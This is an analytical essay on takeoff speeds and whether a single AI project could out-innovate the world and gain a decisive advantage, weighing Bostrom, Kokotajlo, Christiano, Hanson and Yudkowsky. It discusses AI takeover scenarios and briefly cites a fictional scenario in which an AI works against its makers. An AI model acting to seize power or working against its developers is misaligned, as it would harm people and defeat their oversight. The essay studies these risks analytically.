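Ord similarly warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between the leading AI and one a few months behind. In the scenario he considers plausible, the gap would widen while growth accelerated, then hold steady once growth settled into a fast exponential. The gap could become very large even if growth never approached an asymptote.

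### Slowing growth and ceilings

The leader's advantage shrinks if growth slows down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. When a rival starts three months after the leader, the leader's software is about 5 times as good as the rival's. The ratio falls to 1.7 a year after the leader started, and to 1.3 after two years. The rival is still three months behind, but both projects are improving more slowly, so three months of progress makes less and less difference.

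If capability has a fixed limit, the gap eventually closes completely. Suppose each project's capability doubles every 30 days until it reaches the limit. A project with a 90-day lead has eight times its rival's capability when it reaches the limit, four times as much 30 days later, and twice as much after 60 days. After 90 days, the rival reaches the limit too and the projects are equal.

Real growth would probably slow gradually as it approached its limit. If it follows an S-shaped logistic curve with the same initial 30-day doubling time, the leader's advantage starts to shrink well before the leader reaches the limit. When the leader is at half the limit, it has 4.5 times its rival's capability. About three months later, at 90% of the limit, it has 1.7 times as much, and at 99% only 1.07 times as much.

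The first project's advantage then lasts about as long as its original lead, so it has to secure anything it wants to keep permanently within that time. Ninety days is a short time for a government or a company, but an AI that thinks many times faster than people could think through far more in that period. Whether it could also do enough in the physical world depends on how capability turns into control.

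The rival draws level only if both projects have the same ceiling. Some of the limits Ord lists, such as gaps in the training data, could differ between projects. The leader stays ahead for good if its ceiling is higher, but the rival could overtake it if the reverse is true. Once software stops improving, the balance would also depend on who has more chips.

### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

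In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the lags in earlier technology races. Most of his examples came from nuclear weapons and space flight, where the second country was usually a few months to a few years behind the first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik.

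*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to an earlier chapter, gives Bostrom's definitions of takeoff speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. If the lags between AI projects are like those in earlier races, a fast takeoff will almost certainly be over before a second project begins its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects will probably be under way at once, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

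Yudkowsky's early scenarios describe some of the fastest takeoffs. If a takeoff lasted only hours, a seven-day lead would be longer than the takeoff itself. If capability doubled every day, a project seven days ahead would be 128 times as capable as its rival.

Bostrom thought that a lead could also become decisive in a slower takeoff, because progress could speed up after what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence* treats this speed-up as the most likely course, which raises the leader's chances even if the takeoff as a whole is not fast. In the formula, the doubling time falls while the lead stays the same. For example, a two-year takeoff might consist of 20 months of modest progress and four months of very rapid progress, and a three-month lead would cover most of the rapid phase.

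The historical lags are only a rough guide to how far apart AI projects will be. Most of those lags were between two governments with large secret programmes, and a crowded field should produce shorter ones. Suppose each project would reach the threshold at a random date within the same two-year period. The average gap between the first and the second would be eight months with two projects and about two months with ten. This calculation leaves out other influences on a real leader's position, such as a shared discovery that moves every project forward at once.

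### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a soft takeoff

Bostrom's comparison suggests that a soft takeoff is unlikely to produce a single winner. Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He did not assume that the project would use this ability.

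He argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He thought that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910. He concluded from such cases that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. No country did because none got that far ahead.

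Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress take between about four months and three years, so a lead of that length should be enough. Technology projects often have such leads, and he expected a well-funded AI project to be able to keep one for several years. Human spies and careless employees would not leak secrets 10 or 100 times faster just because AI research had sped up. Investors or a parent company could cover the project's losses in the meantime, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year.

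He also modeled how a lead might grow. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use its own secrets and everything that is public. The project with the most secrets has the most knowledge to work with, so it makes discoveries a little faster and adds to its secrets faster than the others. Its lead can grow even if its rivals combined discover more than it does.

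The historical step in Kokotajlo's argument is weaker than he made it sound. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in the world of 1910, because industry then could not have supplied enough. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure came from large countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés took control of Mexico with a tiny force. The example is a fair reply to the claim that size alone decides such contests, but it doesn't show that 30 years is the right lead for a small project.

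Kokotajlo's illustration of how events might unfold also contains a slip. The leader starts a year ahead, its lead narrows to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times industrial-era speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below his 30-year threshold.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that a secretive project would fall behind. He expected AI progress to depend more on computing power, energy, data and other people's software than on a few brilliant people talking to each other. A project has to buy these from the rest of the economy, and it needs something to sell in return. Companies also pay for access to each other's private inventions. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up revenue it could use to develop more, so it has less money and eventually less technology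 than one that sells.

A secret project's lack of revenue would matter more in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a rich parent company funds the project while its competitors sell their AI and double their income every year. After three years the competitors have eight times as much to spend, and a budget that was once the largest is now comparatively small. Kokotajlo's DeepMind example came from a period when AI had little effect on the economy, so it is weak evidence about what investors could afford in such a boom.

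Kokotajlo accepted part of this point, but thought a project could live on investors' money long enough. He also suggested that a government could tax a growing economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project, whose funding would then grow with everyone else's. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. He objected mainly to the idea that a company could do it.

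A company can sell the use of an AI while keeping secret how it built the AI, much as Google sells advertising on its search engine without publishing its ranking methods. The company earns revenue without giving its rivals the underlying discoveries. This weakens Christiano's argument about money, although customers may still learn something from the product, and the best computing power may go to paying users.

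### What Kokotajlo got wrong

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because of an error that none of his critics had noticed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. His model showed that the leader's stock of secrets would grow, and he had inferred that its lead in years would last. But the lead in years can shrink while the stock grows.

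For example, suppose the leader has 90 more ideas than its nearest rival, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival needs about eleven months to reach the leader's current position. Later, the leader is 180 ideas ahead, and the rival gains 1,000 a year. The lead in ideas has doubled, but the rival now needs only about two months to reach the leader's position at that point.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one starts three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formulas above describe this case, where each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the cars' acceleration instead came from a strong wind that pushed both equally, the distance between them would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink sharply.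 Similarly, if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, faster progress mostly helps everyone.

If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead amounts to 30 years' worth of ideas at the old pace. The leader therefore needs ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

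A reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be the one that matters for power. Kokotajlo said it might, but this wouldn't rescue the original argument. If world domination takes 30 years' worth of secret ideas, a project that starts with three years' worth needs ten times as many. Most of its progress would have to come from research its rivals could not use.

Kokotajlo still thought that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs to gain a decisive advantage, and that a single company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. But he told one reader that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. The more widely research is spread among projects, the more strongly faster progress works against a single leader.

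The correction matters less if the acceleration happens inside one company. A laboratory that uses an unreleased AI to do its research gets a boost that its rivals do not share. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the leading car then has a more powerful engine, and the wind accounts for less of its speed. The outcome therefore depends as much on how much of each project's progress comes from public research as on the overall speed of progress.

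### Leads in AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four coauthors, describes this kind of acceleration. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps its best AI for its own research. DeepCent, a Chinese project, steals one of OpenBrain's models. By autumn 2027, DeepCent is still only about two months behind, but OpenBrain's AI is making algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as human researchers would. In two months, it makes progress that would take them roughly eight years.

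In the story, a committee has to decide how to use those two months after OpenBrain's newest AI shows signs of working against its makers. It can keep using the AI, or slow down and risk losing the lead. If capability doubles every 30 days, a leader that spends 60 days of a 90-day lead on safety work cuts its advantage from eightfold to twofold. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the American government helps the company by giving it most of its domestic competitors' computing power.

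The scenario does not treat a two-month lead as automatically decisive. In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs bargain with each other, so the weaker one still has something to offer or threaten. The speeds and the length of the lead are assumptions, so the scenario illustrates how they could interact but is not independent evidence that they are realistic.

### A modest lead in military technology

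In September 2026 Chan and colleagues warned that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads in AI capability into decisive ones. Their main example is a state with a small advantage in military research or operations, especially in cyberspace, where an AI could act without waiting for factories. They add that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke a conflict, because rivals might threaten or attack the leader before it got too far ahead. Their concern fits accelerating growth, because a rival then loses more by waiting than it would under steady growth.

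The paper does not calculate how long a lead would have to be. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why a lead might stay modest. AI could become superhuman at cyberattacks or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give other countries more time to respond. New weapons may also depend on slow experiments and on supply chains for unusual materials, so a state with AI 14 times as efficient as its rival's could have far better designs but no more finished weapons than that rival. Rivals might also acquire the same technology in the meantime. In areas where defence is easier than attack, a gap in capability could even make the situation more stable.

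## Whether one project could out-innovate the rest of the world

To decide the future alone, a project would have to outdo all its rivals, suppliers and customers combined, not just stay ahead of its nearest rival. Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single project could do this.

### Hanson's objection

During the 2008 debate, Hanson looked for a real counterpart to UberTool, his imaginary company whose tools improve one another. The closest he found was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the potential of computers before almost anyone else and led a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson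 concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought this comparison missed the point because an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be improving the inventor, whereas a mouse helps its inventor work without improving their brain.

Hanson restated his objection in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*. He saw "intelligence" as just the average of many mental abilities. The brain contains many specialised parts, or modules, and most tasks use many of them at once. Software also consists of modules, so a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good ones. A system that innovates much better would need thousands of much better modules, which Hanson thought was too much work for a project the size of those that built the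 first nuclear weapons or rockets. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture, or overall design, do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more, and most software improvements had to wait for cheaper hardware.

Hanson compared the idea of a lone superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. A person who heard that something powerful called industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make the whole town submit. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to use them. Hanson had earlier made the same point about cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that makes New York obsolete, because cities work well only when many details fit together.

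Hanson's central point is that better software may well help people write better software, but it does so everywhere. A project pulls away from the world only if this feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside. Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff shows one system's ability rising steeply past a flat line that represents the combined ability of humanity. Hanson objected that the line is flat only because the diagram leaves out the better tools that everyone else would be building in the meantime.

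This argument is a good reply to anyone who goes straight from "AI can improve AI" to "one AI will win", but it assumes that outsiders have tools about as good as the project's own. If a project keeps its best AI for itself, and that AI does most of the research, the feedback is stronger inside the project than outside it.

The two men also disagreed about how much growth the argument requires. Hanson put it at about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by a gain of between 100-fold and a million-fold (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it could develop nanotechnology.

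### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence against Hanson is that humans outperform chimpanzees by far more than the difference between their brains seems to warrant. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. If ability were the sum of many modules, chimpanzees should be nearly as good at technology as people are. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the debate, a sceptic who has never seen a civilisation makes this prediction, reasoning that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

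In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky added an argument based on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. But the brain grew over human evolution, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

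He also pointed out that one species dominates the rest through intelligence, while none of the many poisonous species dominates through poison. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up.

Hanson replied that chimpanzees had no way to copy the human improvements. Useful genes almost never cross from one species to another, so the new kind of brain could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far an innovator can get ahead. Yudkowsky answered that a person could not adopt an AI's improved thinking algorithms. That is true of people, but another AI project might be able to adopt them, and the argument for a single winner has to cover that case too.

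Another possible explanation is that humans crossed a one-time threshold with language, and later writing, which let knowledge build up over generations and across a large population. This accumulation might explain much of why humans can build nuclear power stations and chimpanzees cannot, and greater individual intelligence might explain little of it. An AI that already has access to everything people have written could not gain the same advantage.

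Yudkowsky accepted that humans had probably crossed such thresholds but suspected that some remained. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, extend their brains onto new hardware or rewrite their own mental code, but an AI might do all three. That makes further thresholds plausible, but it does not show that one project would cross them alone, since any AI running on ordinary computers could have the same advantages. Hanson likewise argued that all software shares the advantages Bostrom listed for digital minds over biological ones.

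### One large mind and many small ones

A project with a thousandth of the world's brainpower might still do more than a thousandth of its useful thinking if large groups combine their brainpower inefficiently. Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 internet chess match between Garry Kasparov and "The World". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's count, the voters had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov, but they could share their thoughts only through speech and writing. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member.

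The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the World team's discussion forum during the game, and added a footnote saying this substantially weakened the evidence. He also acknowledged that the team played far better than its best individual members could have, so having many players did help. Chess is also unusually hard to divide up, because everyone has to agree on one move at a time, while many research projects can test different ideas in parallel.

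Yudkowsky thought science also gained surprisingly little from extra people. The number of scientists had risen enormously, yet he did not think the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suggested that bureaucracy, status-seeking and poor communication might be to blame, in which case a single AI spread over many computers might avoid them. But he also suggested that discoveries may have to come one after another because each depends on the last, or that problems may be getting harder. He admitted that in either of those cases, AIs would gain little more than people do from working in parallel. He favoured the first kind of explanation, but noted that the sociology of science was not his field.

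### How much thinking goes into a research problem

Yudkowsky's most direct answer to Hanson was that the rest of the world is a weaker competitor than it seems. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and up to 100 signals a second, give about 10^26 operations per second. An AI project could never buy that much computing power, but humanity applies very little of it to any particular research problem, such as how to improve AI.

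Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the relevant problems, after counting the ways human brainpower is lost. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on other problems. Those who do work on the relevant ones spend decades learning what others already know, and they lose time to sleep, meetings and grant applications. Even at their desks they use only part of their brains on the problem, and those brains did not evolve for science. He estimated that a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, yet a pocket calculator multiplies faster.

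A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose 100,000 people do research on AI for 40 hours a week.

1. Their brains perform 100,000 × 10^16 = 10^21 operations per second while they work.
2. They work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the average is about 2.4 × 10^20.
3. At 10^15 useful calculations per second for each H100 chip, matching them takes about 240,000 chips.

If an AI gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does, a project needs 240,000 chips to match the world's thinking about AI. OpenAI had more than three times that many for research at the end of 2025, so Yudkowsky was right that one company could match it on paper. But if the AI needs a thousand times as many operations, the project needs 240 million chips, about 12 times as many as there are in the world. The result depends much more on the quality of the AI than on the wastefulness of human institutions.

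The more serious problem is that the calculation compares an AI project with unaided people, when the project's rivals would also have AI. Yudkowsky was aware of this. In a footnote, he described Hanson's habit of asking what would happen if there were many AIs of roughly equal ability, and said he found the question less useful because he expected one AI to pull ahead. So the argument explains how an AI that is already far ahead could outdo humanity, but it can't show that one AI would get that far ahead.

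### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano disagreed with much of what Hanson had said about modules and defended gradual progress on simpler grounds. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better version.

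He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research by the time the great one arrives, and many companies will be using it. The first project with a great AI will therefore compete against others whose AI is nearly as good, rather than against unaided people.

A small team could make the decisive leap alone only if every investor had overlooked the chance to fund a less powerful AI earlier. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, another company could probably have raised $5 billion for an AI that would transform the world but couldn't take it over. The earlier company would have had six months of enormous profits, and might also have used an early military advantage to take the later project's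 resources.

Under a test Christiano proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff, with growth of about 19% a year, would be extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

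He also answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for designing technology or doing science, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump overnight when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so if a simple change made their systems ten times as useful, they would probably find it early.

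This weakens the chimpanzee example considerably, but companies look hardest for abilities they can measure and sell. A change that lets an AI run research without supervision might not affect sales or test scores until it is nearly complete.

Gradual progress does not rule out a local takeoff, since one company could make every step and keep the results to itself. Christiano's argument against a single winner depends on there being many well-funded competitors as well as gradual progress.

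### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then argued about it directly, disagreeing about whether a system with most of the technology also has most of the effect. Yudkowsky said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, but he thought it had broken the trend in how well computers played Go. In his view, people can almost always find earlier, weaker systems in hindsight, but these sometimes came only hours earlier and may have given no useful warning.

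Christiano replied that AlphaGo's success came from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the record. He expected large gains to be easy only where few people had spent much money. He thought that by the time AI became powerful enough to take over, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and used up the easy gains.

Yudkowsky answered the claim about mediocre self-improvement with his nuclear comparison, saying that k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 lead to hugely different results. He is right about the eventual outcome. If each improvement leads to 0.999 others, one improvement produces about 1,000 in total and the process stops, while at 1.001 it never stops. But just above the threshold, as in Fermi's pile, the speed depends on how long each round takes. With k at 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds, which is nearly two years if a round lasts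 a day and less than 12 hours if it lasts a minute. A sudden takeoff would need very short rounds or a k that kept rising quickly.

Christiano himself argued that AI would overtake people at improving AI when the two were about equally fast. If an AI overtook people when it could double its capability in ten seconds, he asked, why hadn't a slower one overtaken them earlier? Similarly, if a system could take off in a day, one that could take off in a month should have existed years before.

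This argument is persuasive if developers use each system as soon as it becomes helpful. But Christiano himself thought a hard takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. This might happen if a long pause ended suddenly, or if a single company handed its research over to a model it had been holding back.

They also disagreed about economic growth. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because useful AIs would be held back by the need for permission. AI could already help design a vaccine quickly, for example, but approval still took far longer than the design. An AI dangerous enough to take over would not need permission. Christiano thought that factories, robots, chips and data centres offered enough room for rapid growth, and that at least some countries would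 allow it.

World output has not yet doubled over any four-year period. If superintelligence arrived within a year or two, as some forecasters now think plausible, there would be no time for such a doubling first. Christiano's economic test would then fail, even if the technology had improved in small steps at several companies. He partly conceded this in 2021, saying that a transformation as early as 2025 would violate some of his underlying assumptions.

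Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might bet against the particular path Christiano predicted. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim events had proved him right without saying beforehand what he expected. The complaint is fair, and the lack of such predictions limits how much either side can learn from events before AI reaches the threshold Yudkowsky has in mind.

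### Drexler's AI services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to the single self-improving machine. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task such as translating, designing a part or testing a program. Together they could eventually do everything people can, including developing new services. AI would still improve itself, because some services would help build better ones, but the improvement would come from the whole process of research and development, and no single machine would have to understand and rewrite itself.

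This resembles Hanson's economy of modules, except that AI also supplies much of the innovation. It shows that recursive self-improvement does not need a seed AI. It is weaker as an argument against a single winner, because one company could own the best research services and keep them to itself. A collection of services can also behave much like a single agent if its owner connects them and gives them one long-term goal.

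As Drexler described, companies have automated AI research task by task, with people still choosing most of the goals. But the underlying systems are less specialised than he expected. The same general model usually does the coding, the analysis and the writing, and a developer can turn it into a different "service" just by giving it other instructions.

### What deep learning has changed

Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Within 12 years, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. His claim about modules has held up almost as poorly. Most leading language models are based on the transformer, a fairly simple design that Google researchers published in 2017. A single network learns to translate, program and answer exam questions from data, so nobody had to write a separate module for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3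 had about 100 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as its predecessor GPT-2, and many of its abilities improved together. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that such results had refuted Hanson's view, and that events had gone even further in his own direction than he had expected.

Yudkowsky's view of where general ability comes from has held up less well. In 2008 he and Hanson argued about Cyc, a project built on hand-written facts. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that architecture was overrated and that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, which Hanson found plausible. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake, and said that intelligence was mostly architecture and architecture mostly deep insight. He was right that typing in sentences would not work. But he also expected a well-designed mind to manage with less data than a human, and today's models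 became capable by absorbing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so Lenat and Hanson were right that knowing a lot matters.

No small team has reached the frontier of AI on a modest budget. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Five years later, Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in one quarter, though some of it was for serving customers. Several companies with comparable computing power are competing at the frontier. When Christiano predicted investment and revenues in the trillions, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected bureaucracy to keep AI from earning that much. Investors have behaved much more as Christiano predicted.

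Progress has also come in steps that outsiders could see. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually a large effect on programming speed. Claude came to do most of Anthropic's coding over about 15 months, which is very fast for a change in how an industry works but far slower than a jump in a week.

Christiano had also described a milestone at which AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. The next such doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is close to the first step. But Christiano was talking about the whole field, and METR measured one company. The finding fits his picture of a broad acceleration if other companies are speeding up as much, but looks more like the beginning of UberTool if they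 are not.

Hanson's emphasis on detail has held up better than his ideas about modules. Anthropic says most of its research progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, which is much like Hanson's description of the community Engelbart lacked. But a company with enough chips might soon run such a community internally, with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers looking for the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought no single project could supply.

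For now, it remains possible that one project running many copies of an AI researcher might out-innovate the rest of the world. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and the agents that Kirgis and Kapoor tested responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Copies working inside one project would also miss what Engelbart's successors learned from millions of users. Still, the main obstacle now is how well AIs can do research, and the project's size is much less of an obstacle than Hanson assumed.

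The task also looks less absurd than it did in 2014 because today's projects are so large. At the end of 2025, everyone else combined had only about six to nine times as much AI compute as OpenAI. If better software can make up for fewer chips, OpenAI could match them all with software six to nine times as efficient, which takes between 2.5 and 3.2 doublings in efficiency. At one doubling every 4.5 months, it would need a lead of 11 to 14 months, and at one a month, about three months. A project with only 1/100,000 of the world's resources would need a lead of more than six years at the slower pace. These figures assume that everyone else pools their chips, which is unlikely, and that none of them obtains the leader's improvements.

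## Whether improvements stay inside the project

How large a lead one project can build depends on how much its rivals learn from it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky approached this question by asking why the country that knows the most doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. The reason is that discoveries made in one country soon spread to others. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. China could grow faster because it was catching up and could easily import knowledge that others had already produced.

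Early humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, which could not inherit human genes. Yudkowsky speculated that better brains might have strengthened natural selection for still better ones, but he pointed out that this feedback would not have put humans ahead if the new genes had kept spreading to other primates.

AI projects fall somewhere between these cases. A company can learn far more from a rival than a chimpanzee could inherit from a human, but companies guard their discoveries. And copying helps a follower only until it catches up, after which it has to make its own discoveries.

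### Two scenarios from 2013

Yudkowsky then described an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one. The last column of the table compares them with AI development in 2025 and 2026.

| Condition | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of systems | Designs differ so much that one AI's improvements are of little use to another. | AIs are similar enough to trade code, algorithms and learned knowledge. | Leading systems have broadly similar designs. |
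| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little or none of their research. | Developers keep very few innovations secret. | American leaders keep most methods secret, while some Chinese developers publish more. |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many | About five large American developers and at least six Chinese ones |
| Selling or keeping an improvement | The leader gains more by using it alone. | Selling it to many others earns far more than using it alone. | Companies sell the use of their AI but keep the methods. |
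| Catch-up by laggards | The leader's advantage grows until it can restrict its rivals. | Laggards improve faster by importing cheap knowledge. | Followers copy a lot but remain months behind. |

In the local scenario, a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has lets the first AI sustain its own improvement. Once that AI can predict protein structures well enough to build nanotechnology, a seven-day lead becomes a vast technological advantage. In the global scenario, by the time one project has solved 90% of the protein problem, another has already solved 88%. Each AI's improvement comes mostly from academic research and from an economy full of other AIs.

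Yudkowsky compared selling an innovation to the novelist Stephen King selling a new book. King could keep the book to himself, but he gains much more by selling it to hundreds of thousands of readers and using the money to buy other people's books.

He still leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected self-improvement to produce such large gains that the other conditions would matter little. He illustrated this with an extreme case that he did not believe himself, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. However many projects there were, the next one would almost certainly not find the trick in the same five seconds. The finder would also have no reason to sell it, because it could take more than a billion dollars' worth by staying quiet for five seconds. He allowed one exception, which was that a very large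 mind might inevitably break up into conflicting parts.

The example is sound only because its takeoff is far shorter than any realistic lead. If each generation of AI needs weeks or months of training, rivals have time to notice and copy an advance, so the other conditions matter again.

Yudkowsky was also impressed, though less so, by how incompatible the AI designs of 2013 were. Hanson had argued that successful methods would drive out most of this variety, which would make improvements easier to share. Yudkowsky respected the argument and saw that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms. These points moved him "significantly" towards accepting that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

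A global takeoff might still leave people out. Yudkowsky noted that new thinking algorithms would not transfer easily to human brains, and that an AI would usually get a better return from investing in another AI than in a person. People could stay poor while everyone else grew rich, like the citizens of a country that shuts out foreign investment.

### Published research and staff

Hanson's prediction about designs has largely come true. The leading developers all build large language models, mostly on the transformer, so a training method that works for one will often work for another. But they have become more secretive about their methods. Google published the transformer, whereas OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture or training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic gave similar commercial reasons for its cuts to METR's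 report.

Secrecy does not stop rivals from learning that something is possible. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without fully explaining how it trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1 and described its training method in a paper that other developers could build on.

Employees can carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. That year Meta hired researchers from several competitors for a new superintelligence lab. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so companies there can do little to stop such moves.

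Far fewer researchers move from the United States to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies have fewer chips for experiments and pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But some prominent researchers have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs the AI company Moonshot. The count also doesn't measure how much those who left knew, and one well-placed person may be enough to pass on an idea.

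Staff movement is probably too slow to matter much in a hard takeoff. Suppose 50 people understand an important method and each has a 5% chance per year of joining a rival. The chance that none of them has joined one is about 53% after three months but only 8% after a year. If AI does more of the research, a company may also need fewer people who understand its latest methods, and those who leave will take less knowledge with them.

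### Learning from a rival's product

A company that sells access to its AI also gives rivals a way to learn from it through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same technique to acquire abilities much faster and for much less money than by developing them itself.

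In Yudkowsky's 2013 local scenario, AIs can't trade what they have learned because their designs differ. It is easier for each one to download a large dataset and learn the same lessons again in its own way. He presented this as a barrier between projects, but a rival AI's answers are also a dataset, and a model can learn from them even if its internal workings are completely different.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12 million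 to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

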